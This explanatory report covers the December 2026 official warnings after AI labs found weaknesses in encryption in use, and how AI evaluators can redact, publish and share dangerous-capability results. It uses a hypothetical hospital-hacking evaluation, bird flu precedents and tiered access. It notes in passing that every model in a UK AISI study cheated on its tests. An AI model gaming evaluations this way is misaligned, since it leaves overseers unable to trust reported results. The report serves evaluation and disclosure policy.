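On Monday 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main post-quantum standards. It described an attack that would need a quantum computer far larger than anyone can currently build. Soghoian recounts that outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Rumours that the company had broken encryption had started before the paper appeared, fed by an Anthropic researcher's cryptic social-media post, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. On Wednesday 2 December, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's cyber agency wanted organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

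Later that day the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that this, combined with existing concerns about quantum computers, was "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

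The NSA also issued a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies had consulted the companies and judged that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". They named no algorithms and did not make clear whether they meant the paper Anthropic had published two days earlier.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in guidance accompanying the notice, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some commonly used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA does not approve any of these methods for national security systems, and it did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. For equipment that could not yet be upgraded, it suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve as a stopgap. Amazon,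 Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

On Thursday 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, gave journalists some details the Americans had left out. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use, not the lattice standards. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse said questions about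 who made it and why it was secret were "for NSA".

That evening NIST (2026) said in a short statement that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to switch to them faster. Soghoian noticed that this assessment seemed to concern the published lattice paper, not the secret findings. NIST opened the statement by mentioning recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA together, although Whitehouse had taken care to separate them that same day.

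On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics in recent months, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the Financial Times had reported the companies' role two days before they confirmed it.

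### Conflicting accounts and rumours

News reports disagreed about how serious the problem was. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented the NSA as disagreeing with the US government's assurance that there was no immediate threat, although the NSA had signed that assurance. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

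The official positions were compatible. Spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so an attack that nobody can yet carry out already threatens secrets that must last for decades, while it poses much less risk to someone paying a bill online. But readers had to work this out themselves from two documents that the NSA issued on the same day.

Confusing the secret discovery with the lattice paper was potentially more harmful. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's push to the lattice paper, a natural mistake given the timing. That paper raised long-term doubts about the standards the agencies wanted everyone to adopt, so a manager who thought the warning was about those standards could sensibly have postponed the switch.

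People who seemed to know more than the public supplied some of the missing information. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that officials had briefed his company and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the two main types on the web. Elon Musk posted that no cryptocurrency was safe. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices. Bruce Schneier thought the panic was unwarranted but that the discovery appeared to be "real and important".

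Others tried to deduce the secret. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which methods the NSA wanted removed and concluded that the likely weak point was elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. Schneier then heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had broken P-256, a common curve of that size, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London was more cautious, saying that the cause might be a new attack for ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or better correction of quantum computers' errors, and that no public evidence favoured any of these.

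An unconfirmed rumour shows how "broken" and "no immediate threat" could both be true. An elliptic-curve key's security in bits is normally half its length. John D. Cook passed on speculation that a new method had reduced this to a third of the length. A 256-bit key's security would then fall from 128 bits to about 85, and an attack would take roughly 7 trillion times less work. Cryptographers would certainly call that a break. But 85 bits is still slightly more than the 80 that NIST stopped accepting in 2013, so the attack would take an enormous amount of computing.

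Bitcoin, which relies on 256-bit elliptic curves to prove ownership, fell sharply in price. Within hours of the American warning, someone moved 50 bitcoins out of each of four wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year, according to a CoinDesk report quoted by Tsai.

### Who moved faster

Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the migration of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and Newsroom America reports that Cloudflare also decided to move faster. In October, NIST planned to disallow the older public-key methods after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026), but in December it promised a more aggressive timetable. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, though Whitehouse said that after the discovery, nobody should treat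 that date as optional.

The companies' decisions don't show that a warning can persuade people who haven't seen the evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses themselves and Cloudflare had received a briefing. A better test would be whether hospitals, manufacturers and small banks move faster, but it is too early to know. Many still have much work to do. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) cites Shachar Hirshberg of the security company Artemis, who said that 95 percent of the certificates (files that prove a website's identity) across the company's customers still used 2,048-bit RSA and none were post-quantum.

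Encrypted traffic is further ahead. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates would get this protection without doing anything. To protect much of the public, then, the warning only had to persuade a fairly small number of large suppliers, and officials can brief some of them privately.

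Moving faster is also risky. Soghoian fears a wave of repairs like those made for Y2K in the late 1990s, when organisations fixed computers that could not handle the year 2000, but this time without years of planning and testing. He cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. A vague warning makes this risk worse, because a manager who doesn't know which systems are exposed may rush to change all of them.

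### The case for withholding the details

The best argument for secrecy is that nobody can quickly fix a mathematical flaw in an encryption algorithm. Users can often install a software fix within days, but they can replace a weak algorithm only by changing every device that relies on it. Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs told gHale that manufacturers build the encryption into laptops, routers and badge readers at the factory, so owners will have to buy new ones. Publishing the attack could leave such equipment exposed for years.

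Most defenders can also choose the right response without the details. Postlethwaite noted that every explanation he considered possible would justify moving to post-quantum cryptography. If the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak, naming the algorithm may help attackers more than defenders.

This is less true for organisations that cannot switch yet. If the weakness affects only elliptic curves, they could use RSA for now, but if it also affects RSA, they would be wasting their money. The NSA's advice about 3,072-bit RSA was useful to them, but it was also the kind of detail Valsorda used to draw his conclusions. An agency can rarely give precise advice without revealing something about the evidence it is withholding, and in this case experts had a plausible guess within a day or two.

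There may also have been no demonstration to publish. Marin Ivezic, who writes about post-quantum cryptography, said his sources told him the company expected to need at least six months to demonstrate the attack. In his view, officials assumed that rivals would soon make the same discovery, so a secret way to break codes was worth less to them than giving companies time to protect themselves. If Ivezic is right, the agencies warned people while there was still time to prepare, but before anyone could offer the kind of proof that settled the HAWK case. In that case, even full publication might have started a long argument among mathematicians.

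### Soghoian's objections

Soghoian criticises NIST for leaving out what users most needed to know, including which algorithms were affected and whether the problem involved quantum computers. NIST also did not link to its statement from its home page or news pages. The most useful technical information came from the NSA instead. Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak for the government.

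He also asks whether the NSA already knew. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses had always existed, and only people with access to classified information can say who found them first. The NSA told operators to remove methods it already did not approve for its own most sensitive systems. That could be a sign of earlier knowledge, or it could reflect the larger safety margins that an agency protecting long-lived secrets has good reason to require. After Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders can't be expected to assume the innocent explanation, so the NSA is a poor choice as the only messenger even when its warning is true.

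Briefed cryptographers could have helped most by telling the public how severe the attack was. One could have said "I have read the attack, and your bank account is safe this year" without describing the method. Each extra person who knows the secret might leak it, and Schneier's source suggests that somebody had already talked. But the secrecy left public discussion to people who knew less. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, the MIT professor who had hosted a private meeting in November about Anthropic's lattice work, complained of conspiracy theories on social media, though he agreed that the field was moving quickly.

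### What a warning needs if its evidence stays secret

A network manager normally reads the evidence to find out whether a problem affects the organisation, how bad it is, what to do about it and whether the claim is true. Officials who withhold the evidence have to supply these answers themselves. They also have to agree on one official voice, because readers can't use the evidence to decide between conflicting statements. And they should say when the next update will come, since people who expect one have less reason to rely on rumours.

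| A warning should cover | What the December statements provided | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | The NSA addressed national security systems, NIST told everyone to start with critical systems, and the NCSC reassured ordinary bank customers | Which algorithms, or which kinds of civilian system, are exposed |
| How badly | "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread". The NCSC did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery | Any estimate of when an attack might become practical |
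| What to do | Adopt the post-quantum standards. The NSA gave practical steps, such as listing where an organisation uses encryption and planning for devices that nobody can upgrade | Agreement on speed. The US wanted faster action, while the UK kept its dates |
| Who has confirmed it | The NCSC called the discovery valid, and two companies had separately found weaknesses | How the NCSC checked, and whether the companies had found the same weakness |
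| One official voice | Three US agencies signed one statement | The NSA's own notice sounded more alarming, and NIST spoke separately a day later |
| When more will follow | NIST promised a revised timetable soon | A date. The companies gave none for publishing their methods |

Several of these gaps were not needed to keep the attack secret. By 5 December the NCSC or the companies had said publicly that the discovery was separate from the lattice paper, that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it. None of this identified an algorithm, so the US agencies could probably have said it all on 2 December. One sentence saying that the discovery was separate from the lattice paper would have prevented the most harmful misunderstanding.

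The advice on what to do was the strongest part of the warning, mainly because it was not new. Cryptographers had been preparing the post-quantum standards since the middle of the previous decade, so officials only had to tell people to speed up an existing plan. A state evaluator will often have no such plan. If it found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the public could do nothing useful with the finding, and a warning without evidence might only frighten them. The developer and the health authorities would have more use for the finding.

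One office should issue the instructions, while others say separately whether they have checked the finding, and how. Whitehouse's confirmation was useful because he spoke for a different government, but it would have been more useful if he had explained whether NCSC mathematicians had worked through the attack or had accepted an American assessment. The prime minister's office also said it agreed with the NSA, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), but a political endorsement adds little to a technical one. NIST is a reasonable choice to issue instructions to civilian users, as Soghoian suggests, provided that its staff have seen the evidence and feel free to disagree with the NSA.

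The agencies could easily have set a date for the next update without promising to reveal the attack. If they had committed to reviewing the advice publicly in mid-January, whether or not anything had changed, managers would have known how long they would need to rely on the information they already had in their planning.

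## How much of an evaluation report can be redacted before it stops being useful?

An evaluator can usually remove most of a report on a dangerous capability, because most of its pages are logs, prompts and attack code. But if the evaluator also removes a few harmless numbers, such as how many times it ran the test, readers can no longer tell what the findings mean. Redaction can also be hard to carry out. In 2011 and 2012, US officials tried to have the key details cut from two scientific papers on bird flu, but the journals eventually published both in full.

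### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections have died. By 2011 two research groups with US government funding had made versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both papers before publication.

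On 20 December 2011 officials announced the board's advice that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The members were unanimous and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they argued that publishing only the basic result would bring the most benefit for the least risk, because it would warn health officials that nature might produce such a virus without showing anyone how to make one.

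The advice was not binding. According to the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals' editors would consider cutting the details only if flu researchers and the laboratories that monitor the virus could still get them. The government promised to find a way to give them access.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, some from countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. Some pointed out that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because neither research team had used new methods. Monitoring laboratories also wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. Redaction would have withheld the information defenders most needed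 without reliably keeping it from a skilled attacker.

No one could find a practical way to share the details privately, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) lists the obstacles. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists qualified, store the documents and assess new applicants for years afterwards. Scientists talk to colleagues and build on results in later papers, so the system would also have needed penalties for passing the details on. Export rules differed between countries. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries that supply flu samples can expect to share the benefits of the research, so some might have stopped supplying them if the US government had withheld the results.

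The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome these problems, since the government already vets scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. But when the board met again on 29 March, officials were still looking for a system.

By then Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone do harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus. They also doubted that monitoring laboratories were well enough equipped to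 make much use of the details.

*Nature* and *Science* published the H5N1 studies in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. *Nature*'s editors decided never again to consider redacting key details or showing them only to selected readers. *Science*'s editors still favoured an international system for sharing such details with people who needed them.

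The board's change of mind doesn't prove that redaction can't work. Its members had seen revised papers, new evidence about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing, and had learned that no system for sharing the details existed. The board never stated how much each factor influenced its decision. The WHO group rejected redaction more directly, but it included people involved in the research, who had an interest in publishing it.

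AI evaluators have some advantages over the flu researchers. They write their own reports, so they don't need to persuade a journal to cut anything. Most of their readers also need less detail. A laboratory monitoring flu viruses has to know which genetic changes to look for, but a hospital can install security updates without knowing which prompts made a model attack a simulated hospital.

In November 2012 the NSABB described four features of flu research that might justify changing what scientists publish, when, or to whom:

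- It could lead to substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing, scarce or weak.
- Misusing the information would take little further knowledge and no rare skills or materials.

The board did not require all four, and thought that a severe enough danger could decide the matter by itself. An AI evaluator can usefully ask the same questions, as long as it asks them about each part of a finding separately.

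### A hacking report, part by part

Suppose a state evaluator tests an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, on a simulated hospital network. The model fails in all ten runs using standard software. Specialists spend five weeks improving the prompts and tools, and then the model takes over the network in six of ten new runs. In one of them, it discovers an unknown flaw in a real appointment-booking program that the evaluator had installed. The table gives a reasonable decision for each of the five parts of the finding.

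| Part | Decision | What the evaluator publishes | What a reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline claim | Publish | With its safeguards off, the model can take over a small hospital network that nobody is defending | Nothing |
| Score with its uncertainty | Publish | 6 of 10 runs, a 95% interval of 31% to 83%, and how far each failed run got | Nothing |
| Description of the tasks | Make less precise | 20 to 30 machines, software three to six months out of date, no security staff, an ordinary employee's login to start with | Whether the test used the reader's own products. A scientist can build a similar network but not the same one |
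| Elicitation method | Publish an outline and withhold the exact prompts and code | The computing budget, the kinds of tools, the five weeks of work, and the 0 of 10 before it | The means to repeat the test exactly |
| Working output | Withhold | How many logs the staff read, and whether they found cheating | Direct proof that the model did what the evaluator reported |

Attackers learn from the headline that such a model is worth trying, but they don't get a method, and hospitals can act on it. The headline has to include the conditions of the test. The evaluator tested only one network, which nobody was defending, so "The model can take over hospital networks" would overstate the result. The evaluator should be vaguer only where the headline would give away the weakness, for example by naming a broken encryption scheme.

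The score meets none of the board's four conditions. An attacker might use it to estimate how many attempts to pay for, but could get the same estimate by making a few attempts.

A full description of the tasks would be more useful to attackers, because a map of the network and a list of products would show them which real hospitals to try. Here the evaluator should replace exact figures with ranges that contain them. If the software was four months out of date, the report could say "three to six months", which is less precise but still true. Saying only "ordinary hospital software" would hide more, but it could lead a manager with a fully updated network to think the result applied to it.

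The elicitation method needs the most careful redaction. Attackers might be able to use the exact prompts and agent software against real hospitals, and with the next model too. But readers need to know how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's capabilities. NAAIMES is a network of state evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. Its joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A public report could give the number of changes and the improvement after each round without quoting a prompt.

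NAAIMES also warns that elicitation can overfit, meaning the evaluator's adjustments suit one particular test and make the model look more capable than it is. In the hospital example, the evaluator should therefore disclose whether the specialists used the same network for their five weeks of work and for the final ten runs. If they did, the model might do much worse on a different network. Disclosing this takes one sentence and doesn't help an attacker.

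The working output includes an attack on a real, unpatched program, so it meets all four of the board's conditions. The program's vendor needs the details immediately, but the public report need only mention that the evaluator reported one flaw to a vendor. The evaluator could still publish, as evidence, code that works only on an invented program.

Without the logs, outsiders can't check whether the model cheated, and every model in UK AISI's study of cheating did. The evaluator can at least report how many logs its staff read and what they found. Reading all ten logs should be practical, because UK AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and compare their interpretation with the log.

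State evaluators have accepted the principle of withholding only some details, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls "selective disclosure". The Canadian AI Safety Institute developed the idea in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of ISED, Canada's industry department. The institute favours maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, attack methods and test questions that developers could train on. Instead of publishing a hazardous dataset, it suggests that evaluators explain how they made and validated the questions, and perhaps add some artificial examples.

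McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a more detailed checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote it for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, but thought it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the safeguards active during the test. Most of this information would be useless to an attacker, and an evaluator can address many of the criteria in a few sentences. *STREAM* allows developers to omit sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and makes a statement about them in the report. A state evaluator would need another body to review its omissions in the same way.

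*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a later comparison of developers' reports with the checklist, gives another reason to publish more than the minimum, which is that more experts can then see how a test works and suggest improvements.

The share of pages removed from a report is a poor measure of how much useful information it has lost. Readers learned almost nothing from the 132 pages the US government released about its testing framework, while two pages on the hospital test could give a manager and a legislator most of what they need.

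### Why the number of runs has to stay

An official trying to simplify the hospital report might replace "6 of 10" with "60 percent". The percentage is correct, but it hides the fact that the evaluator ran the test only ten times. With so few runs, the model's true success rate, meaning how often it would succeed over unlimited runs, might be quite different from 60 percent.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of plausible rates. It includes every true rate *p* that is close enough to the observed rate for chance to explain the gap. For 6 successes in 10 runs, at the usual 95 percent level, *p* has to satisfy

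(0.6 − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 10

The left side measures how far the observed rate is from the true one. The right side is the largest gap that chance would ordinarily produce in ten runs. Solving for *p* gives a range of about 31 to 83 percent. The exact interval is more cautious and slightly wider.

| Result | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
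| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

Suppose the government requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds more than half the time. A model that succeeds in 600 of 1,000 runs is clearly over the limit, but if it succeeds in 6 of 10, there are too few runs to tell. A reader who sees only "60 percent" would probably treat the two results alike.

Readers also need the number of runs to judge whether the specialists' work made a difference. Ten failures in ten runs give an interval of 0 to 28 percent, which doesn't overlap with the later 31 to 83 percent, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

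Rating a model "low", "medium" or "high" instead of giving a score makes the problem worse. The hospital result would probably count as "medium", although its interval runs from what most people would call low to what they would call high.

Reports should also distinguish the number of tasks from the number of attempts. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks and succeeds in 240 of the 400. Treating the attempts as independent gives an interval of 55 to 65 percent. But some tasks may be much easier than others. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds at the 24 easiest tasks and always fails at the other 16. The repeats then add no information, and the interval for 24 successes in 40 is 45 to 74 percent. NIST has published a statistical method that separates task difficulty from other sources of variation, and tested it on 22 models.

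Overlapping intervals can also make a ranking unreliable, as with Kimi K3 and its rivals. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may not be better.

The number of runs does not help an attacker, so an evaluator that redacts it for security reasons is either careless or hiding a weak test.

### What people can infer from a missing report

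Redaction can also fail if the evaluator publishes some reports and shelves others. Suppose it tests ten models and finds four dangerous. It withholds 80 percent of its reports on the dangerous models, or 3.2 of the 4 on average. It also withholds 20 percent of its reports on the safe models, or 1.2 of the 6, for ordinary reasons such as staff shortages. That leaves 4.4 models without a published report, and 3.2 of those are dangerous. Anyone who sees that a tested model has no report can conclude that it has a 73 percent chance of being dangerous, up from 40 percent.

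In general, if a share *d* of tested models is dangerous and the evaluator withholds a share *a* of dangerous results and *b* of safe ones, then

chance that a model with no report is dangerous = *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*)

When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out and the answer is *d*, so the missing report reveals nothing. When *a* is larger than *b*, a missing report raises the odds of danger by a factor of *a*/*b*, which is 4 in the example. So if the evaluator wants its silence to reveal nothing, the decision to withhold must not depend on the result.

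| Policy for ten tested models | Dangerous results withheld | Safe results withheld | Chance that a model with no report is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold 80% of dangerous results and 20% of safe ones | 3.2 of 4 | 1.2 of 6 | 73% |
| Withhold 80% of both | 3.2 of 4 | 4.8 of 6 | 40% |
| Withhold everything | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 40% |
| Publish everything | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | Every model has a report |

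Under this rule, the evaluator has to suppress another 3.6 safe results for every ten models to hide dangerous results at the same rate as before without giving them away. Customers don't learn that those models are safe, and their developers don't get credit for it. Some developers will probably publish their good results themselves, which makes the models without published results look even more likely to be dangerous. If every developer with a safe model does this, outsiders can identify all the dangerous ones.

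The easier way to follow the rule is to publish a report on every model and cut the same parts from all of them. Before each kind of test, the evaluator decides which parts the report will contain. A hacking report, for instance, would always give the headline and the score but never the exact prompts. The evaluator then has to publish some alarming headlines that officials would rather keep quiet. It also has to leave harmless prompts out of reports on weak models, so scientists lose information they could safely have had.

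Evaluators can reveal a result without noticing, even when they withhold it. If they redact only high scores, readers can infer that a redacted score is high. Delays can also reveal results, if reports on safe models come out in two weeks and reports on dangerous ones take three months. Withholding results whenever the developer objects has the same problem, because developers are more likely to object to bad results.

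CAISI comes close to following the rule for American models. It has published no report specifically on one since 2024, so readers can infer almost nothing about whether a particular American model is dangerous from the lack of a report on it. But the public doesn't learn about reassuring findings either.

Attacks on encryption are the hardest case, because even the headline may be too dangerous to publish. If the evaluator announced every year that a model had found no weakness in the encryption banks use, its silence in the year a model found one would alarm everybody. To avoid that, it would have to say nothing in the other years as well. Complete silence may be justified for a few tests of this kind. For ordinary hacking tests, where defenders can act on a warning, the evaluator should always publish the headline and the score.

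### Secret test questions

Evaluators also keep test questions secret to prevent contamination, which is when questions get into a model's training data. Some add distinctive text to published questions so they can later check whether a model has seen them, but ISED notes that it is generally hard to keep anything public out of training data.

Even if evaluators publish only some of their questions, developers can use those to generate thousands of similar ones and train on them. The Canadian institute therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce contamination substantially, though evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

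Evaluators can also use the secret questions to estimate contamination. Suppose an evaluator divides 200 questions at random, publishes half and keeps the rest secret. A later model gets 80 of the published questions right and 62 of the secret ones. The two halves were about equally hard, so the model had most likely seen the published questions or others like them, and its score on the secret half is the better estimate of its ability.

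State bodies are well placed to keep such questions because they don't sell models and will still be around to test later ones. In 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Test questions lose some of their value with use, even if they stay secret. If a developer submits ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, it has partly fitted the model to the test without seeing any of the questions. The evaluator can limit this by restricting how often a developer may submit a model and by replacing some questions each year.

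Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can't check whether the answer key is right or whether the questions have much to do with real attacks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing at least one question with a sample answer, and stating whether it is typical. They illustrate this with an invented biology question that has the dangerous words removed. Readers can still see what kind of task it is, roughly how long each missing passage was, and that the question was slightly harder than the average one in the test.

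Readers can't tell from one example whether the answer key is correct. To judge that, they need to know how many questions there are, who wrote them, whether other experts checked the answers and how often the graders disagreed, all of which a report can include without revealing a question.

### Does leaving out the elicitation method prevent replication?

Leaving out the exact prompts and software will stop some people from reproducing a dangerous result, but it mostly just slows down those with skill and money. As with the bird flu papers, the missing details are easier to guess if the evaluator combined well-known techniques. Attackers can also make up for worse prompts by paying for more computing power, which UK AISI found raises a model's success rate at hacking tasks.

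AI is also making it easier to fill in missing details. Even honest authors rarely write down everything they did, so anyone repeating an experiment has to fill the gaps by trial and error. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) compare this to open-ended research and have trained a fairly small model to do it by directing coding agents.

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent try to reproduce the results of four papers from the papers' own materials. Across twelve runs, it matched all 158 results on its lists. However, the agent did not divide the papers into results the same way each time, and some runs reproduced the numbers more closely than others. Nobody had tried to hide anything in these papers, either. An evaluator that deliberately removed its prompts would leave a bigger gap, so this success is only weak evidence that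 an agent could fill it.

In October 2026, UK AISI reported a test closer to the evaluator's problem. It examined whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information, and what this meant for schemes that restrict access to such tools. If an agent can rebuild a tool from its description, a developer who publishes the description but restricts the tool only delays access to it.

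Omitting the method works best when the method depends on something rare, such as secret intelligence about how a foreign group operates or advice from one of a handful of experts. Even a capable agent may not be able to reconstruct a method like that. But if the evaluator spent five weeks adjusting public software, a determined group could probably do similar work in a similar time, and perhaps faster with AI. They would already know from the headline that the effort could succeed.

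Redacting an evaluation's methods may hinder scientists more than attackers. An attacker can use any method that works, but a scientist who wants to check the evaluator's score needs the same method, since a lower score may only mean that the scientist's prompts were worse.

The outline reduces this loss. Another team that knows the computing budget, the kinds of tools and the amount of specialist work can make a comparable effort. If it still gets a very different score, it has a reason to ask the evaluator for an explanation. Publishing the outline helps attackers plan, since they learn that five weeks of work turned ten failures into six successes, but they would still have to do that work themselves.

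## Who should see the full results, and on what terms?

Very few people need everything in a government evaluator's report. An evaluator can use tiered access, giving different groups different amounts of detail, with stricter conditions for more dangerous findings. Technology companies did something similar in 2017, when they kept two serious processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, secret for about six months. The biggest companies had time to prepare fixes, but many smaller ones had little or no warning.

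### Five tiers and their terms

The table sets out reasonable terms for each tier, using the earlier example of a model that took over a simulated hospital network and found an unknown flaw in a real appointment-booking program. Vetted researchers and defenders need different material, but they share a tier because the evaluator has to check who they are in the same way.

| Tier | What it needs | What it may do | What binds it |
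|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The headline, the score, the number of runs and an outline of the test | Anything | Nothing |
| Vetted researchers | The exact tasks and prompts | Repeat the test and publish whether the result holds | A contract that lists the facts to withhold and has an end date |
| Vetted defenders | The products and settings that failed, and the signs of such an attack | Repair and watch their own networks | Identity checks, a list of named staff and a ban on resale |
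| The model's developer | The full logs, and the prompts that drew the ability out | Improve its safeguards and comment on the report | A testing agreement, with no training on the questions and no veto over publication |
| Allied evaluators | The methods and results, plus logs if they are checking a claim | Run their own test and reach their own verdict | An agreement between governments not to pass anything on without consent |
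| Cleared officials and legislators | The evaluator's judgement, its doubts, and the chance to question staff and see the evidence | Set policy, and say publicly whether the evidence supports the report | Secrecy law, and a rule against offensive use |

Researchers should work on the evaluator's own computers. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommend much the same for risky biology software. A developer that hosts a tool can monitor users' requests and keep the safeguards in place. Once users download the tool, they can remove the safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back.

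The developer gets the most technical detail because only it can change the model. The company that makes the booking program needs to know only about the flaw in its own product. Legislators have little use for attack code, but they need to be able to ask the testers how sure they are of the results.

An evaluator could share its findings on the condition that recipients use them only for defensive work. OpenAI's contract for government users of its less restricted cyber models sets the same condition. The condition would be hard to enforce against an intelligence agency, though, because the agency would keep its use of the material secret.

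AI developers have a simpler scheme for biology tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides results into those for the public, those for trusted expert networks and those that stay private. Information moves to a wider group only if there is high confidence that it won't help anyone do harm or draw attention to a dangerous idea. That default is sensible for laboratory protocols but too strict for sample sizes and confidence intervals.

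### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them in advance. This leaves traces in the cache, a small store of fast memory. Spectre and Meltdown let attackers use those traces to work out the contents of memory they should not have been able to read, including passwords and encryption keys. Cloud servers were most at risk, because many customers run programs on the same machine.

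The first companies learned of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in June 2017. Project Zero, a Google security team and one of several groups that found the flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to issue a fix. It allowed much longer because the repairs were complex, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018), and the companies planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

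Manion told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that advance warnings of security flaws work best when they follow the supply chain. For the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm had to be told first. Microsoft, Google and Apple also had to know, because their operating systems needed changes, and there was a case for telling the largest cloud companies. Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that had coordinated such disclosures for 30 years, but nobody told CERT/CC about the two flaws until they were public.

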